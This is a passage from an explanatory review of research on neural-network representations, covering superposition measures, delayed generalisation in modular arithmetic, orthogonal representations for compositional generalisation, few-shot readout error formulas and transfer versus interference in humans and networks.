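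and the amount of superposition is ψ = F/N, where *N* is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues count anything above 1 as superposition.

Bereska and colleagues measured ψ on two other algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting short sequences, while reducing the number of dimensions in the networks. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3. As it got narrower, ψ rose and levelled off at 1. Narrowing the reversal network beyond about 12 effective features, or the sorting network beyond about 10, reduced the number of features and eventually ruined performance. They suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference would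 be too frequent to filter out.

A low ψ does not by itself rule out superposition, because the formula ignores the feature directions. A layer of 100 neurons might represent 1,000 features, most of them so rarely active that F is only 50. Its ψ would be 0.5, even though 1,000 directions must overlap in 100 dimensions. The collapse in performance is therefore better evidence than ψ that networks cannot make much use of superposition for reversal and sorting.

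Bereska and colleagues also followed a small network as it learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. The number of effective features fell sharply when the network began to generalise. They suggest that the network had stored the training pairs in many superposed features and then replaced them with a compact rule. This fall fits their account but does not show that the earlier features overlapped. The experiment also used only one random seed.

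Other measures of compactness change later, so a network can solve the unseen pairs well before its embedding becomes compact. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Khanh, 2026) tracked the embedding's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. In one network, the rank was about 48 at generalisation and fell to about 12 with much longer training. In every network Khanh tested, with or without LayerNorm (which rescales a layer's activations), some compression came after generalisation, and adding LayerNorm to a transformer delayed more of it.

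### Why the rule arrives late

A fall in the number of features does not explain why a network that already fits its training pairs should change its solution. The best-known explanation is the size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) argues that solutions that only fit the training data tend to have larger weight norms than those that generalise, so weight decay gradually moves the network from one to the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) adds that the general solution produces equally large outputs with smaller weights. The weight norm of a lookup table grows with each pair it stores, but that of the circles does not depend on the number of pairs. With few enough pairs, the table should therefore have the smaller norm, and networks that have already generalised can indeed stop generalising when retrained on a smaller set. This resembles the simplicity bias, with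 the weight norm as the measure of simplicity.

Nanda and colleagues' network followed this pattern. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes and built the circles over the next 8,000, while its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution. Without regularisation, their networks never generalised.

Some later work supports a role for the norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) varied depth, architecture, activation function and regularisation, and found that weight decay had the most influence on whether and when networks generalised. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) held the norm constant by rescaling the weights after every step. Modulo 59, the network generalised at every norm they tried, but the typical time rose from about 1,500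 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 13,400 at 1.15 times. The effect was weaker with LayerNorm, because the size of most weights no longer determines the size of the output.

Other results show that generalisation does not require the norm to fall. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the norm kept growing. In He and colleagues' experiment, the norm was still growing when the test loss first dropped, although weight decay was already pruning unwanted frequencies. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the transition to the size of each update relative to the weights. Weight decay increases this relative size by shrinking the weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and found that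 a fall in the entropy of the representation signalled approaching generalisation better than the norm did.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay in a simple model. In their data, one weak feature determines the label exactly, and many irrelevant features match some of the training labels by chance. The model fits the irrelevant features quickly, but the time it takes to learn the useful feature is roughly inversely proportional to that feature's strength. Too much weight decay prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. Weight decay may still help to preserve a solution, since *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that generalisation without it can collapse after about ten million steps.

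The norm therefore affects how quickly networks without normalisation generalise, but a falling norm is neither the only cause of generalisation nor required for it. None of these explanations of the delay relies on overlap between features.

### From dense arithmetic to sparse language

Modular addition shows that generalisation does not require superposition, if one accepts sines and cosines as the features. Superposition is also of little use in this task. Every number has a position on every circle, so the features are active on nearly every input, whereas the toy networks packed in extra features only when most were usually absent. The task needs at most p − 1 directions, and the layers have room for them.

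Language differs in both respects. Most of the properties a language model represents are absent from any given passage, and there appear to be far more of them than dimensions. For one 512-neuron layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues give two estimates, 5,600 and 10,000 effective features, which put ψ at about 11 or 20. The values depend on the sparse autoencoder, but the contrast with sorting and reversal is large. A language model probably cannot avoid overlap as the addition network does, by giving every feature its own orthogonal direction. Studying arithmetic cannot settle whether the resulting overlaps help a language model generalise.

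The held-out pairs also come from the same table as the training pairs, so solving them is generalisation rather than transfer to a new source or task. But each held-out pair is a new combination of two numbers that usually appear separately in the training pairs, and factorised representations are meant to explain success on such combinations.

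## Recognising unseen combinations of familiar things

Photographs of a person sitting on a cat are rare, so a model's training data may contain none of them, even if it contains thousands of a cat sitting on a person. The model should still recognise the person in both. More training data cannot cover every combination, because ten properties with ten values each already give ten billion combinations.

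Overlap seems to make unseen combinations harder to recognise. If nearly all the elephants in the training data are grey, and the directions for "elephant" and "grey" overlap as those for "Christmas" and "December" did, then a pink elephant also raises the reading for "grey". Orthogonal directions would avoid this error, so on the factorised account, transfer to new combinations needs directions that don't overlap.

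### Three requirements and a training rule

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a formal version of this position in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Their theorem concerns embeddings, the lists of activations that a model outputs for whole images. CLIP, one of the models they study, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. To check whether an image contains a person, one takes the inner product of its embedding with the embedding of the text "a photo of a person". The text embedding acts as a linear readout, which has to work whatever else is in the picture.

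The theorem describes each image by *k* concepts, such as colour and shape, with *n* values each. The encoder is fixed, and each concept gets a linear readout trained on some of the n^k combinations. Uselis and colleagues require three things:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the embedding space makes the readouts report that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted training set get every concept right on every combination.
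- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted training sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone requires a minimum number of dimensions. For linear readouts to get every combination of *k* concepts right, the representation needs at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept has.

The training rule is gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. If a flat boundary can separate two classes, this rule eventually finds the *maximum-margin* boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

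For concepts with two values, the theorem implies that in any system meeting all these conditions, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing one concept must move the embedding at right angles to the change for any other concept. A permitted training set can be either any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of them, or one combination plus the *k* others that differ from it in a single concept. Conversely, embeddings of this form are enough for the readouts to transfer from such sets.

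### The proof on four images

For example, two colours and two shapes can make a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. Both rules permit training on any three of these four images.

Suppose the blue square is missing, so the blue circle is the only blue example. The colour boundary then lies halfway between the blue circle and the nearest point on the line segment joining the two red images. The colour score is scaled to be +1 at that red point and −1 at the closest blue point, which is the blue circle.

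Each of the four images is the only example of its colour in one of the four possible training sets. Stability makes the colour readout the same in all four sets, so both red images must score exactly +1 and both blue images exactly −1. By the same argument, the shape score is +1 for both circles and −1 for both squares.

The colour readout fixes the direction and length of the step from the closest blue point to the closest red point, so this step is also the same in every training set.

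- Without the blue square, the step leads from the blue circle to somewhere on the segment between the red circle and the red square. It can only lower the shape score or leave it unchanged.
- Without the red square, the step leads to the red circle from somewhere on the segment between the blue circle and the blue square. It can only raise the shape score or leave it unchanged.

The same step must change the shape score by the same amount, so that amount is zero. The step therefore leads from the blue circle exactly to the red circle and, by the same reasoning, from the blue square to the red square, so the four points form a parallelogram. Since changing colour doesn't change the shape score, the colour step is at right angles to the shape step, and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

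### Without stability, some overlap is harmless

A slanted parallelogram shows how much of this depends on stability. Its corners are the red circle at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (*s*, 1) and the blue square at (1 + *s*, 1). The colour step and the shape step overlap more as *s* increases.

| Slant *s* | Cosine between colour and shape steps | Same colour readout from every training set? | Missing image always read correctly? |
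|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | No | No |

In the last row, training without the red square puts the colour boundary at a horizontal position of 0.5. The red square is at 0.6, so the readout classifies it as blue. But when the blue square is left out instead, the readout still classifies it correctly, so success depends on which combination is missing. Errors begin at s = 0.5, where the cosine is 0.45.

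Transfer by itself therefore allows moderate overlap between two concepts, though with many concepts the errors could add up. Exact orthogonality follows only if different training sets must also produce identical probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call this requirement an idealisation and expect it to hold only approximately in practice. Without it, embeddings need not even be sums of one vector per concept. They construct embeddings from which linear readouts can identify every combination, although such a sum explains as little as 32% of the variance. The readouts' decision boundaries can then pass extremely close to the data, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

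### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then checked how close existing models come to this geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images came from three datasets that systematically vary known properties: simple drawn shapes (dSprites), photographs of objects (MPI3D) and computer-generated animals in different settings (PUG-Animal).

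They estimated a vector for each value, such as "red", by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value. Then they measured how much of the variance a sum of these vectors explains, after restricting the embeddings to directions that the readouts use and rescaling those directions to equal variance.

| Measure | Pretrained models | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained by the sum | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
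| Average size of the cosine between different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

Each pretrained model beat the random network on every dataset, but about half the variance remained unexplained. This unexplained variance was spread over many directions, so no single missing feature accounts for it.

To link geometry to performance, they trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum scored higher on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The relationship held when they trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where most models were almost perfect.

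This is a correlation across models, and a generally better encoder might score higher on both measures without one causing the other. The combinations were also held out only from the readouts' training. The encoders had already trained on enormous image collections, which may have included similar combinations. Readouts made from captions with CLIP's text encoder provide a partial check, because they never train on the test datasets. The correlation also appeared with these readouts, including on ImageNet-AO, a dataset of unusual adjective-noun pairings.

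A model could score perfectly on these tests without representing how the concepts in an image relate to each other. If an embedding is the sum of its parts, a red cube beside a blue sphere has the same embedding as a blue cube beside a red sphere, since both are red + cube + blue + sphere. Such embeddings could encode the presence of both the cat and the person but not which is on top. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts does not capture these relations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) examines scenes with two objects and finds only a partial grid of colours and shapes in CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, the grid is more distorted in image embeddings than in text embeddings.

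### What a readout can do with good parts

Orthogonal parts make it easy to identify the colour or shape of a new combination. Many tasks require more, such as comparing two objects or using one part to decide which other part matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out which of these tasks a readout can perform correctly on unseen combinations.

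They assume a fixed representation in which the inner product of two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. The representation may also encode whole combinations, so a readout can learn any training set. They prove that for an input with two parts, the readout's answer always has the form

answer = (value for part 1) + (value for part 2) + (value for this particular pair)

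The readout can use the last term only if the pair appeared in training. For a new pair, it can only add the values of the two parts. With three or more parts, it can also use any smaller combination that appeared in training.

This is enough for adding two quantities. It is also enough for transitive ordering, such as inferring A > C from A > B and B > C, because the readout can give each item a rank and compare the ranks.

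Transitive equivalence looks similar but is impossible. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the readout should give a positive answer when both items are in the same group. If none of these pairs appeared in training, it needs

- a positive answer for (A, C) and for (D, F);
- a negative answer for (A, F) and for (D, C).

The two positive answers add up to the values of A and D in first position plus those of C and F in second position. The two negative answers add up to the same total, and that total cannot be both positive and negative. So no choice of values works, and more training on other pairs doesn't help.

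### Failures with an ideal representation

A readout can also fail on tasks that it could solve in principle. If the representation encodes pairs as well as their parts, training spreads the answer over both, because this keeps the weights small. When a pair is new, the part of the answer assigned to pairs is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

For addition, they derive its size exactly. Let *q* measure how strongly the representation encodes each part, with q = 0.5 if it encodes only the two parts and nothing about the pair. Let *p* be how many of the values appear in training with every other value. If the values average zero in both the full set and this subset, the readout multiplies the right answer for a new pair by

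p·q / (1 + (p − 2)·q)

Suppose the values run from −4 to 4, training includes only sums containing a zero, and q = 0.4. Then p = 1 and the factor is 0.67, so the readout gives 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 4 it gives 6.2. Only q = 0.5 makes the answer exactly 7 for every *p*. Sums of the kind in Uselis and colleagues' theorem therefore avoid the leak, but a linear readout from a pure sum cannot solve tasks in which the parts interact.

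One such task has a context that determines which of two features decides the answer. Each feature indicates category X or Y. Suppose training leaves out every input in which feature 1 indicates Y and feature 2 indicates X:

| Feature 1, feature 2 | Answer in context 1 (feature 1 decides) | Answer in context 2 (feature 2 decides) | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | X | X | Yes |
| X, Y | X | Y | Yes |
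| Y, Y | Y | Y | Yes |
| Y, X | Y | X | No |

Answering X in context 1 and Y in context 2 is right for two thirds of the training data, and the readout can memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the missing combination. Whether the readout learns it depends on how strongly the representation encodes the combination of context and feature, compared with the context alone.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in image networks trained end to end on pairs of digits or photographs. In the context task, three standard architectures scored below chance on the combinations missing from training, but above chance when fewer were missing. In the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. Moving the two digits further apart in the image made a convolutional network encode the pair less strongly, and its answers shrank less, as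 the theory predicts. The results match the theory only qualitatively, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large models. Still, the results show that a representation with well-separated parts does not guarantee transfer, because the choice of training combinations also matters.

### When the directions must overlap

None of these failures comes from a shortage of dimensions. If a layer has more independent concepts than dimensions and every combination can occur, Uselis and colleagues' minimum of *k* dimensions rules out linear readouts that are always right. Superposition relies on only a few features being active at once, so not every combination occurs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether new combinations of those few features remain readable.

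The earlier example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose training includes features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A readout for feature 1 can be set at right angles to feature 2, so that feature 2 does not disturb it. Its reading is then

0.87·f_1 − 0.87·f_3

This works perfectly in training, where features 1 and 3 are never active together. But when both are active at strength 1, the reading is zero, so feature 1 seems to be absent.

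The activations still determine which features are active and how strongly. If strengths cannot be negative and at most two features are active, each pair of features occupies its own third of the plane. The third in which the activations lie identifies the pair, and their position within it gives the two strengths. *Sparse inference* generalises this by searching, separately for each input, for a small set of active features that reproduces the activations. It requires the feature directions, which together form the *dictionary*.

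Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested recognition of unseen combinations with 50 to 10,000 artificial features, packed along random directions into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test only with features from the second half. Sparse inference with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whatever the number of features. With up to 500 features, sparse inference with a learned dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear readout. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over reading the activations directly.

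A sparse autoencoder could fail because its encoder, which estimates all the strengths in one pass, handles new combinations badly, or because it has learned the wrong directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoder's dictionary of directions and replaced its encoder with a separate search for each input. Accuracy hardly improved, so they attribute the failure to the dictionary. Learning the dictionary by a classical method worked with 100 features and enough data, but with 5,000 features its directions were also badly wrong. This matters for any study that uses sparse autoencoders to estimate features.

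Sparse inference also needs fewer dimensions than linear readouts. With a million features, 100 of them active, sparse inference needs about 920 dimensions and linear readouts need about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A language model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two.

These results count against overlap when readouts are linear, but not against superposition as a way of storing features. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and might filter out some of the interference, but the experiment did not examine this. The directions were also random, so the overlaps did not follow relations in the data. Learned overlaps could make new combinations easier or harder to recognise. In the small networks described earlier, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which is the worst arrangement if they later occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues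 also tried sparse inference on two language models, where it was slightly more accurate on average than linear readouts (95.8% against 95.6% for Gemma-2-2B). Those tests used familiar kinds of text, so they provide little evidence about new combinations.

### Orthogonal between concepts, overlapping within them

The theorem of Uselis and colleagues allows the values of a single concept to overlap. The change from red to blue must be orthogonal to the change from circle to square, but red and orange could have similar directions. A readout trained to recognise warm colours on red objects would then partly transfer to orange ones, and would still work on shapes that it wasn't trained on in either colour.

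The clearest support comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated each token from five hidden processes, without giving the networks the number of processes. Tracking every joint state would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only ten. About ten dimensions held 95% of the variance in the networks' activations, and each process had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Within each subspace, the activations formed the shape that the theory predicts for that process, with contexts that lead to similar predictions close together.

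Wider networks with enough dimensions for the joint representation behaved similarly, so a shortage of dimensions did not explain the preference for separate subspaces. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began with separate subspaces, although this somewhat reduced their accuracy, and added dimensions later. This early preference could help with new combinations, but the experiment measured the geometry of the representations and did not test performance on withheld combinations.

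Larger models show a similar arrangement for colour. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) estimates directions for colours and shapes in three models that process both images and text. Colour and shape varied along independent axes, and similar hues clustered together. Replacing the "red" direction with the "blue" one made a model describe a red rose as blue, so the models use these directions. In text embeddings, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) finds colours arranged in a loop in the order of the colour wheel, much like the circle of months.

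The high cosines that Uselis and colleagues report within concepts (0.53 to 0.55 on average, against 0.09 to 0.12 between concepts) are weaker evidence than they appear, because the team subtracted each concept's average vector first and ignored the sign of the cosine. This procedure always gives 1 for a concept with two values, and it gives 0.5 for one with three equally different values even if the original vectors were orthogonal. Several concepts in the team's datasets have only two or three values.

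ImageNet-AO avoids most of this problem because it uses 80 nouns and 80 adjectives. For one CLIP model, the average was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. The noun-adjective average is lower, as expected, but only slightly, perhaps because most pairs of nouns are unrelated. The arrangement of the learned vectors is more convincing evidence. In dSprites, the vectors for size and vertical position lie in order almost along a line, and those for orientation form a smooth curve.

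Overlap within a concept also has a drawback. Savietto and colleagues found that models made more errors, or were less confident, when the directions involved were more similar. This happened both when models searched for an object among several others and when they judged which colours were most alike. The similarity that could help a model treat many shades as red may also make it confuse two shades in the same picture. These findings are also correlations, and similar colours are harder to tell apart for reasons other than the model's geometry.

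Overlap within a concept can also be described as shared coordinates, as with the numbers in modular addition. Hues on a circle need two coordinates, and sizes on a line need one. Described this way, the representation is factorised within concepts as well as between them. The compromise is then compatible with structured superposition but does not require it, especially for ordered properties such as hue and size, which need few dimensions. The two descriptions are harder to reconcile for nouns such as "cat" and "sofa", which have no obvious short list of coordinates.

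## Learning a new task from few examples

Uselis and colleagues' theorem describes readouts trained until their boundaries stop moving. A new task often comes with only a few labelled examples, and the best representation then depends on how many there are. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) derive a formula for a readout's error on new tasks after any number of examples in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. Their 2024 preprint, an earlier version with the same title, gives the full proof.

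### Four quantities that determine the error

Suppose *d* hidden variables describe each input, such as the size, position and angle of an object. A task sorts the inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, T_1·z_1 + … + T_d·z_d, where the z's are the hidden variables. One task might separate objects on the left from objects on the right, and another might separate large objects from small ones. Each task has its own random weights T, so the tasks share only the hidden variables.

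The network stays fixed, and only a readout learns. Its weights are an average of the training activations h, with a plus sign for one class (y = +1) and a minus sign for the other (y = −1):

v = (1/p) · (the sum of y·h over the *p* training examples)

This is what one step of gradient descent from zero would give, up to the step size, so the training-step formula applies.

Wakhloo and colleagues assume that the hidden variables and the activations are jointly Gaussian, and that there are many neurons, variables and examples. The average error over all tasks is then

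error = (1/π) · arctan √( π/(2p·c²·D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

- *c* is the **correlation** with the hidden variables. It adds up the squared covariances between every neuron and every variable, and divides by the total variance of both.
- *D* is the **effective dimension** of the activations. It is 10 if they vary equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.
- *f* is the **separation of the hidden variables** from each other. Its highest value is 1, which uncorrelated variables of equal variance reach when their directions are orthogonal and equally long.
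- *s* is the **separation of signal from noise**. It is large when activity unrelated to the hidden variables stays out of their directions, and infinite when no such noise falls on them.

The separation *f* can be calculated from the overlap matrix. For uncorrelated variables with equal variance and directions of length one,

1/f = 1 + (the sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² over all pairs of different variables, each counted twice) / d

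### An error that more data cannot remove

Only the term with *c* and *D* contains the number of examples. When examples are few, this term dominates, so the readout needs a strong signal and many dimensions. More dimensions help because they reduce the overlap between the irrelevant parts of the training activations and those of a new input. As examples accumulate, the term shrinks to zero, and the remaining error depends only on *f* and *s*.

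The part due to *f* is interference, because with unlimited examples the readout's weights settle in the direction of T_1·w_1 + … + T_d·w_d. For 100 independent variables and no noise, the formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | 100 orthogonal directions | 50 pairs with an overlap of 0.8, in 100 dimensions | 100 directions spread evenly over 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 34% | 35% |
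| 1,000 | 12% | 24% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 21% | 25% |

The two kinds of overlap produce similar error rates here, but only the overlap in 50 dimensions is caused by having too few dimensions. No linear readout of that layer can average below 25% error, because the layer keeps only half of the directions in which the variables vary. In 100 dimensions, the paired directions are still distinguishable. A readout trained by least squares could separate them and eventually make no errors, so the 21% is a limit of the simple averaging rule. Wakhloo and colleagues found that the errors of a more powerful linear classifier correlated strongly with those of the simple readout in all their data, but the two need not level off at the same error.

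The variables in this theory are also active on every input. If most were usually inactive, a nonlinear decoder could filter out much of the interference, as it does in the toy networks.

### The best code for scarce data

Wakhloo and colleagues also work out which representation minimises the error. If the hidden variables are uncorrelated, the best code gives them orthogonal directions, however many examples there are. It does not treat them all equally, though. A variable that varies more usually contributes more to the weighted sum, so it reveals more about the labels. If ω_i is the variance of variable *i*, the activations should vary along its direction in proportion to

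ω_i / (2p·ω_i + π·(ω_1 + … + ω_d))

The best code compresses low-variance variables when examples are few and expands them as data accumulate. If one variable has nine times the variance of another, it should get nine times as much of the activations' variance when there are very few examples, but both should get the same amount when examples are unlimited. A few examples are not enough to learn how a low-variance variable affects the labels, so giving it much of the activations' variance would mostly add noise to the readout.

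Variables in real data are often correlated, and the best code then makes their principal components orthogonal instead of the variables. For two variables with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the principal components are their sum and their difference, and the sum has nine times the variance. The formula then gives the overlap between the two variables' directions. The middle column of the next table shows the result for 50 such pairs.

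| Training examples | Cosine if the variables are correlated but tasks weight them independently | Cosine if the variables are independent but tasks weight them similarly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.19 | 0.72 |
| 500 | −0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | −0.78 | 0.06 |

Variables that rise and fall together should therefore get directions that point somewhat apart, the opposite of what we would expect from structured superposition. The difference between these variables is small in the data, so the representation has to amplify it before a simple readout can use it.

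This result depends on the choice of tasks. The weights T are random, so a task is as likely to need opposite answers for January and February as similar ones. Wakhloo and colleagues note that favouring some tasks has the same effect as rescaling the hidden variables. The last column of the table shows a case where some tasks are favoured, using pairs of independent variables whose weights have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. With 50 examples the best directions overlap strongly, and with 5,000 they are almost orthogonal.

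So the same theory can favour structured overlap, but only when data are scarce and related features tend to need the same answer. It isn't enough for the features to occur together. The taxi network loosely fits this pattern, since intersections with the same legal moves had similar directions that spread out during training. But these cosines are calculated for linear readouts with enough dimensions for every variable, and nobody has tested them on a trained network.

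Researchers often measure a variable's direction by averaging the activations over inputs in which the variable is high. For the correlated pairs, these averages would have cosines of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.82 even though the directions have negative overlap, because when one variable is high, its partner usually is too. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the directions of correlated features overlap.

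### Tests on networks, monkeys and rats

To test the formula, Wakhloo and colleagues measured the four quantities in various representations and compared the predicted error with that of actual readouts. In one test, they trained a small network on 500 tasks based on 40 hidden variables, then trained readouts on each layer for 300 new tasks. The predicted errors closely matched the actual ones. Both kinds of separation improved from layer to layer until the last hidden layer, but not in a network with random weights. Very different geometries could also give similar errors. Each ReLU raised the dimension and lowered the correlation, and each linear step did the reverse, but the error hardly changed.

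A harder test used an image network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body. The hidden variables were the points' 24 coordinates, whose distribution is far from Gaussian. The predicted errors were slightly off but accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the actual errors across layers.

The formula also worked on recordings from two visual areas, V4 and IT, in macaques looking at objects of varying size, position and angle. Readouts did better on activity from IT, which comes later in visual processing. The largest change from V4 to IT was better separation of signal from noise, rather than of the variables from each other.

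The rat recordings address the prediction that the best code changes with experience. Eight rats learned a W-shaped maze over eight sessions, with position and velocity as the hidden variables. The readout error accounted for about half the variation in the rats' performance between sessions. After the fourth session, when performance had levelled off, the dimension rose and the correlation fell, as the theory predicts. Before that, the dimension had fallen and the correlation had risen. Wakhloo and colleagues attribute this earlier trend to a starting code that was far from optimal. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute. They also warn that the dimension measured from a limited number of recording sites may differ from that of the whole brain region.

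The mouse, macaque and rat data had far fewer hidden variables (24, six and four, respectively) than dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions did not force any of this overlap. The experiments also did not vary the overlap to test whether new tasks became easier or harder. They show that the geometry predicts a readout's error on the same kind of input, but not that overlap causes or prevents transfer.

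### Generalising against telling apart

Overlap that spreads learning to similar items can also make those items harder to tell apart. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact law for this trade-off. Its model receives two items and a probe, and chooses each item with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. In the generalisation test, the probe is a third item, and the right answer is the closer of the two. In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of the two.

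In the simplest version, two items have a similarity of 1 if they are within a certain distance of each other and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the share of all items within that range of a typical item. In the identification test, the model has to guess only if the other item is also in range, which has probability *b*. It guesses right half the time, so

identification accuracy = 1 − b/2

In the generalisation test, the model is always right if exactly one of the two items is within range of the probe, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses, so

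generalisation accuracy = 1/2 + b(1 − b)

| Share of items in range, *b* | Generalisation | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |

A wider range improves generalisation but worsens identification until each item resembles half of the others. Beyond that point, both get worse. Generalisation is worse still if some regions are more crowded than others. Identification accuracy also falls quickly as the model handles more items at once. With b = 0.5, it is 75% for two items, 47% for four and 20% for ten.

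This law does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a wider layer would not remove the trade-off. The trade-off does require a limited range. If similarity fell off exponentially and the model could compare even minute similarities exactly, a steeper fall would improve both kinds of accuracy. The law also assumes that the model uses the same measure of similarity to generalise and to identify. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover representations built from parts. A network with separate directions for "ape" and "chimpanzee marks" could use the first to generalise and the second to identify.

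Only one of their tests involves overlap forced by a lack of dimensions. In it, they trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 50 items in ten dimensions. When the network's only task was to reproduce its input, identification improved but generalisation did not. The forced overlaps acted as background noise, and the amount of noise predicted where identification would stop improving. When they trained the network to judge which items were close together on a circle, identification and generalisation both improved at first, but generalisation then declined while identification kept improving. Similarity in the network fell gradually with distance, so the simple law fitted only roughly, but a version in which similarity falls linearly fitted well.

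The trade-off also appeared in an image network trained on photographs of birds. The more its training rewarded judging which species were closely related, the worse it became at recognising individual species. The evidence from language models is more limited. Nurisso and colleagues asked three language models which of two people was born closer to a given year, and accuracy fell when that year was far from both birth years. This supports the assumption of a limited range, but the researchers did not test identification, so they could not show a trade-off.

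### Reusing a rule, and losing it

A related problem arises when a network learns tasks one after another, because it may overwrite the earlier learning that it reuses for the new task. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared 305 people with 305 small networks, each given the same sequence of trials as one of the people.

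The participants learned where six imaginary plants grew on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. In task A, the winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer position, for example 120° clockwise. Task B had six new plants, and its angle was either the same as before, shifted by 30° or shifted by 180°. Participants then returned to the plants of task A, without feedback on the winter positions.

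People who could reuse the rule from task A did better at the start of task B. Holton and colleagues score accuracy as 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one on the opposite side of the ring. Between the end of task A and the start of task B, accuracy fell by about 0.24 less with the same rule than with a 180° shift, and by about 0.18 less with a 30° shift. The drawback appeared when people returned to task A. They were more likely to apply the rule from task B if it had differed by 30° than by 180°, with a difference in probability of about 0.2. The networks showed the same pattern more strongly, completely replacing the old rule after a 30° shift but keeping it after a 180° shift.

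The difference comes from how the networks used their hidden layers. With the same rule or a 30° shift, both tasks used the same two-dimensional plane of the layer. With a 180° shift, task B used a new plane at right angles to the first, partly because the networks gave positions as coordinates. Moving a point to the opposite side of the ring reverses the sign of both its coordinates, so for any two plants from different tasks, the summer and winter contributions to the inner product of the correct outputs cancel, which makes those outputs orthogonal. The networks could therefore learn the "most different" task without disturbing the old one, but other kinds of dissimilar task might cause more damage.

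The hidden layer had 50 units for only 12 plants, so a shortage of units did not cause this sharing. The sharing also doesn't require different features to overlap. A single pair of coordinates that both tasks use would explain the faster learning and the forgetting equally well.

In the group whose rule shifted by 30°, 80 people had learned task B. When they returned to task A, 38 of them applied task B's rule ("lumpers") and 42 went back to task A's rule ("splitters"). Holton and colleagues could imitate both groups by changing only the size of the networks' first-layer starting weights. Small weights led to compact representations shaped by the task, and large ones preserved a random, high-dimensional code.

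| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks with small starting weights | Networks with large starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on switching to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy for a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for summer positions, which had to be memorised | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

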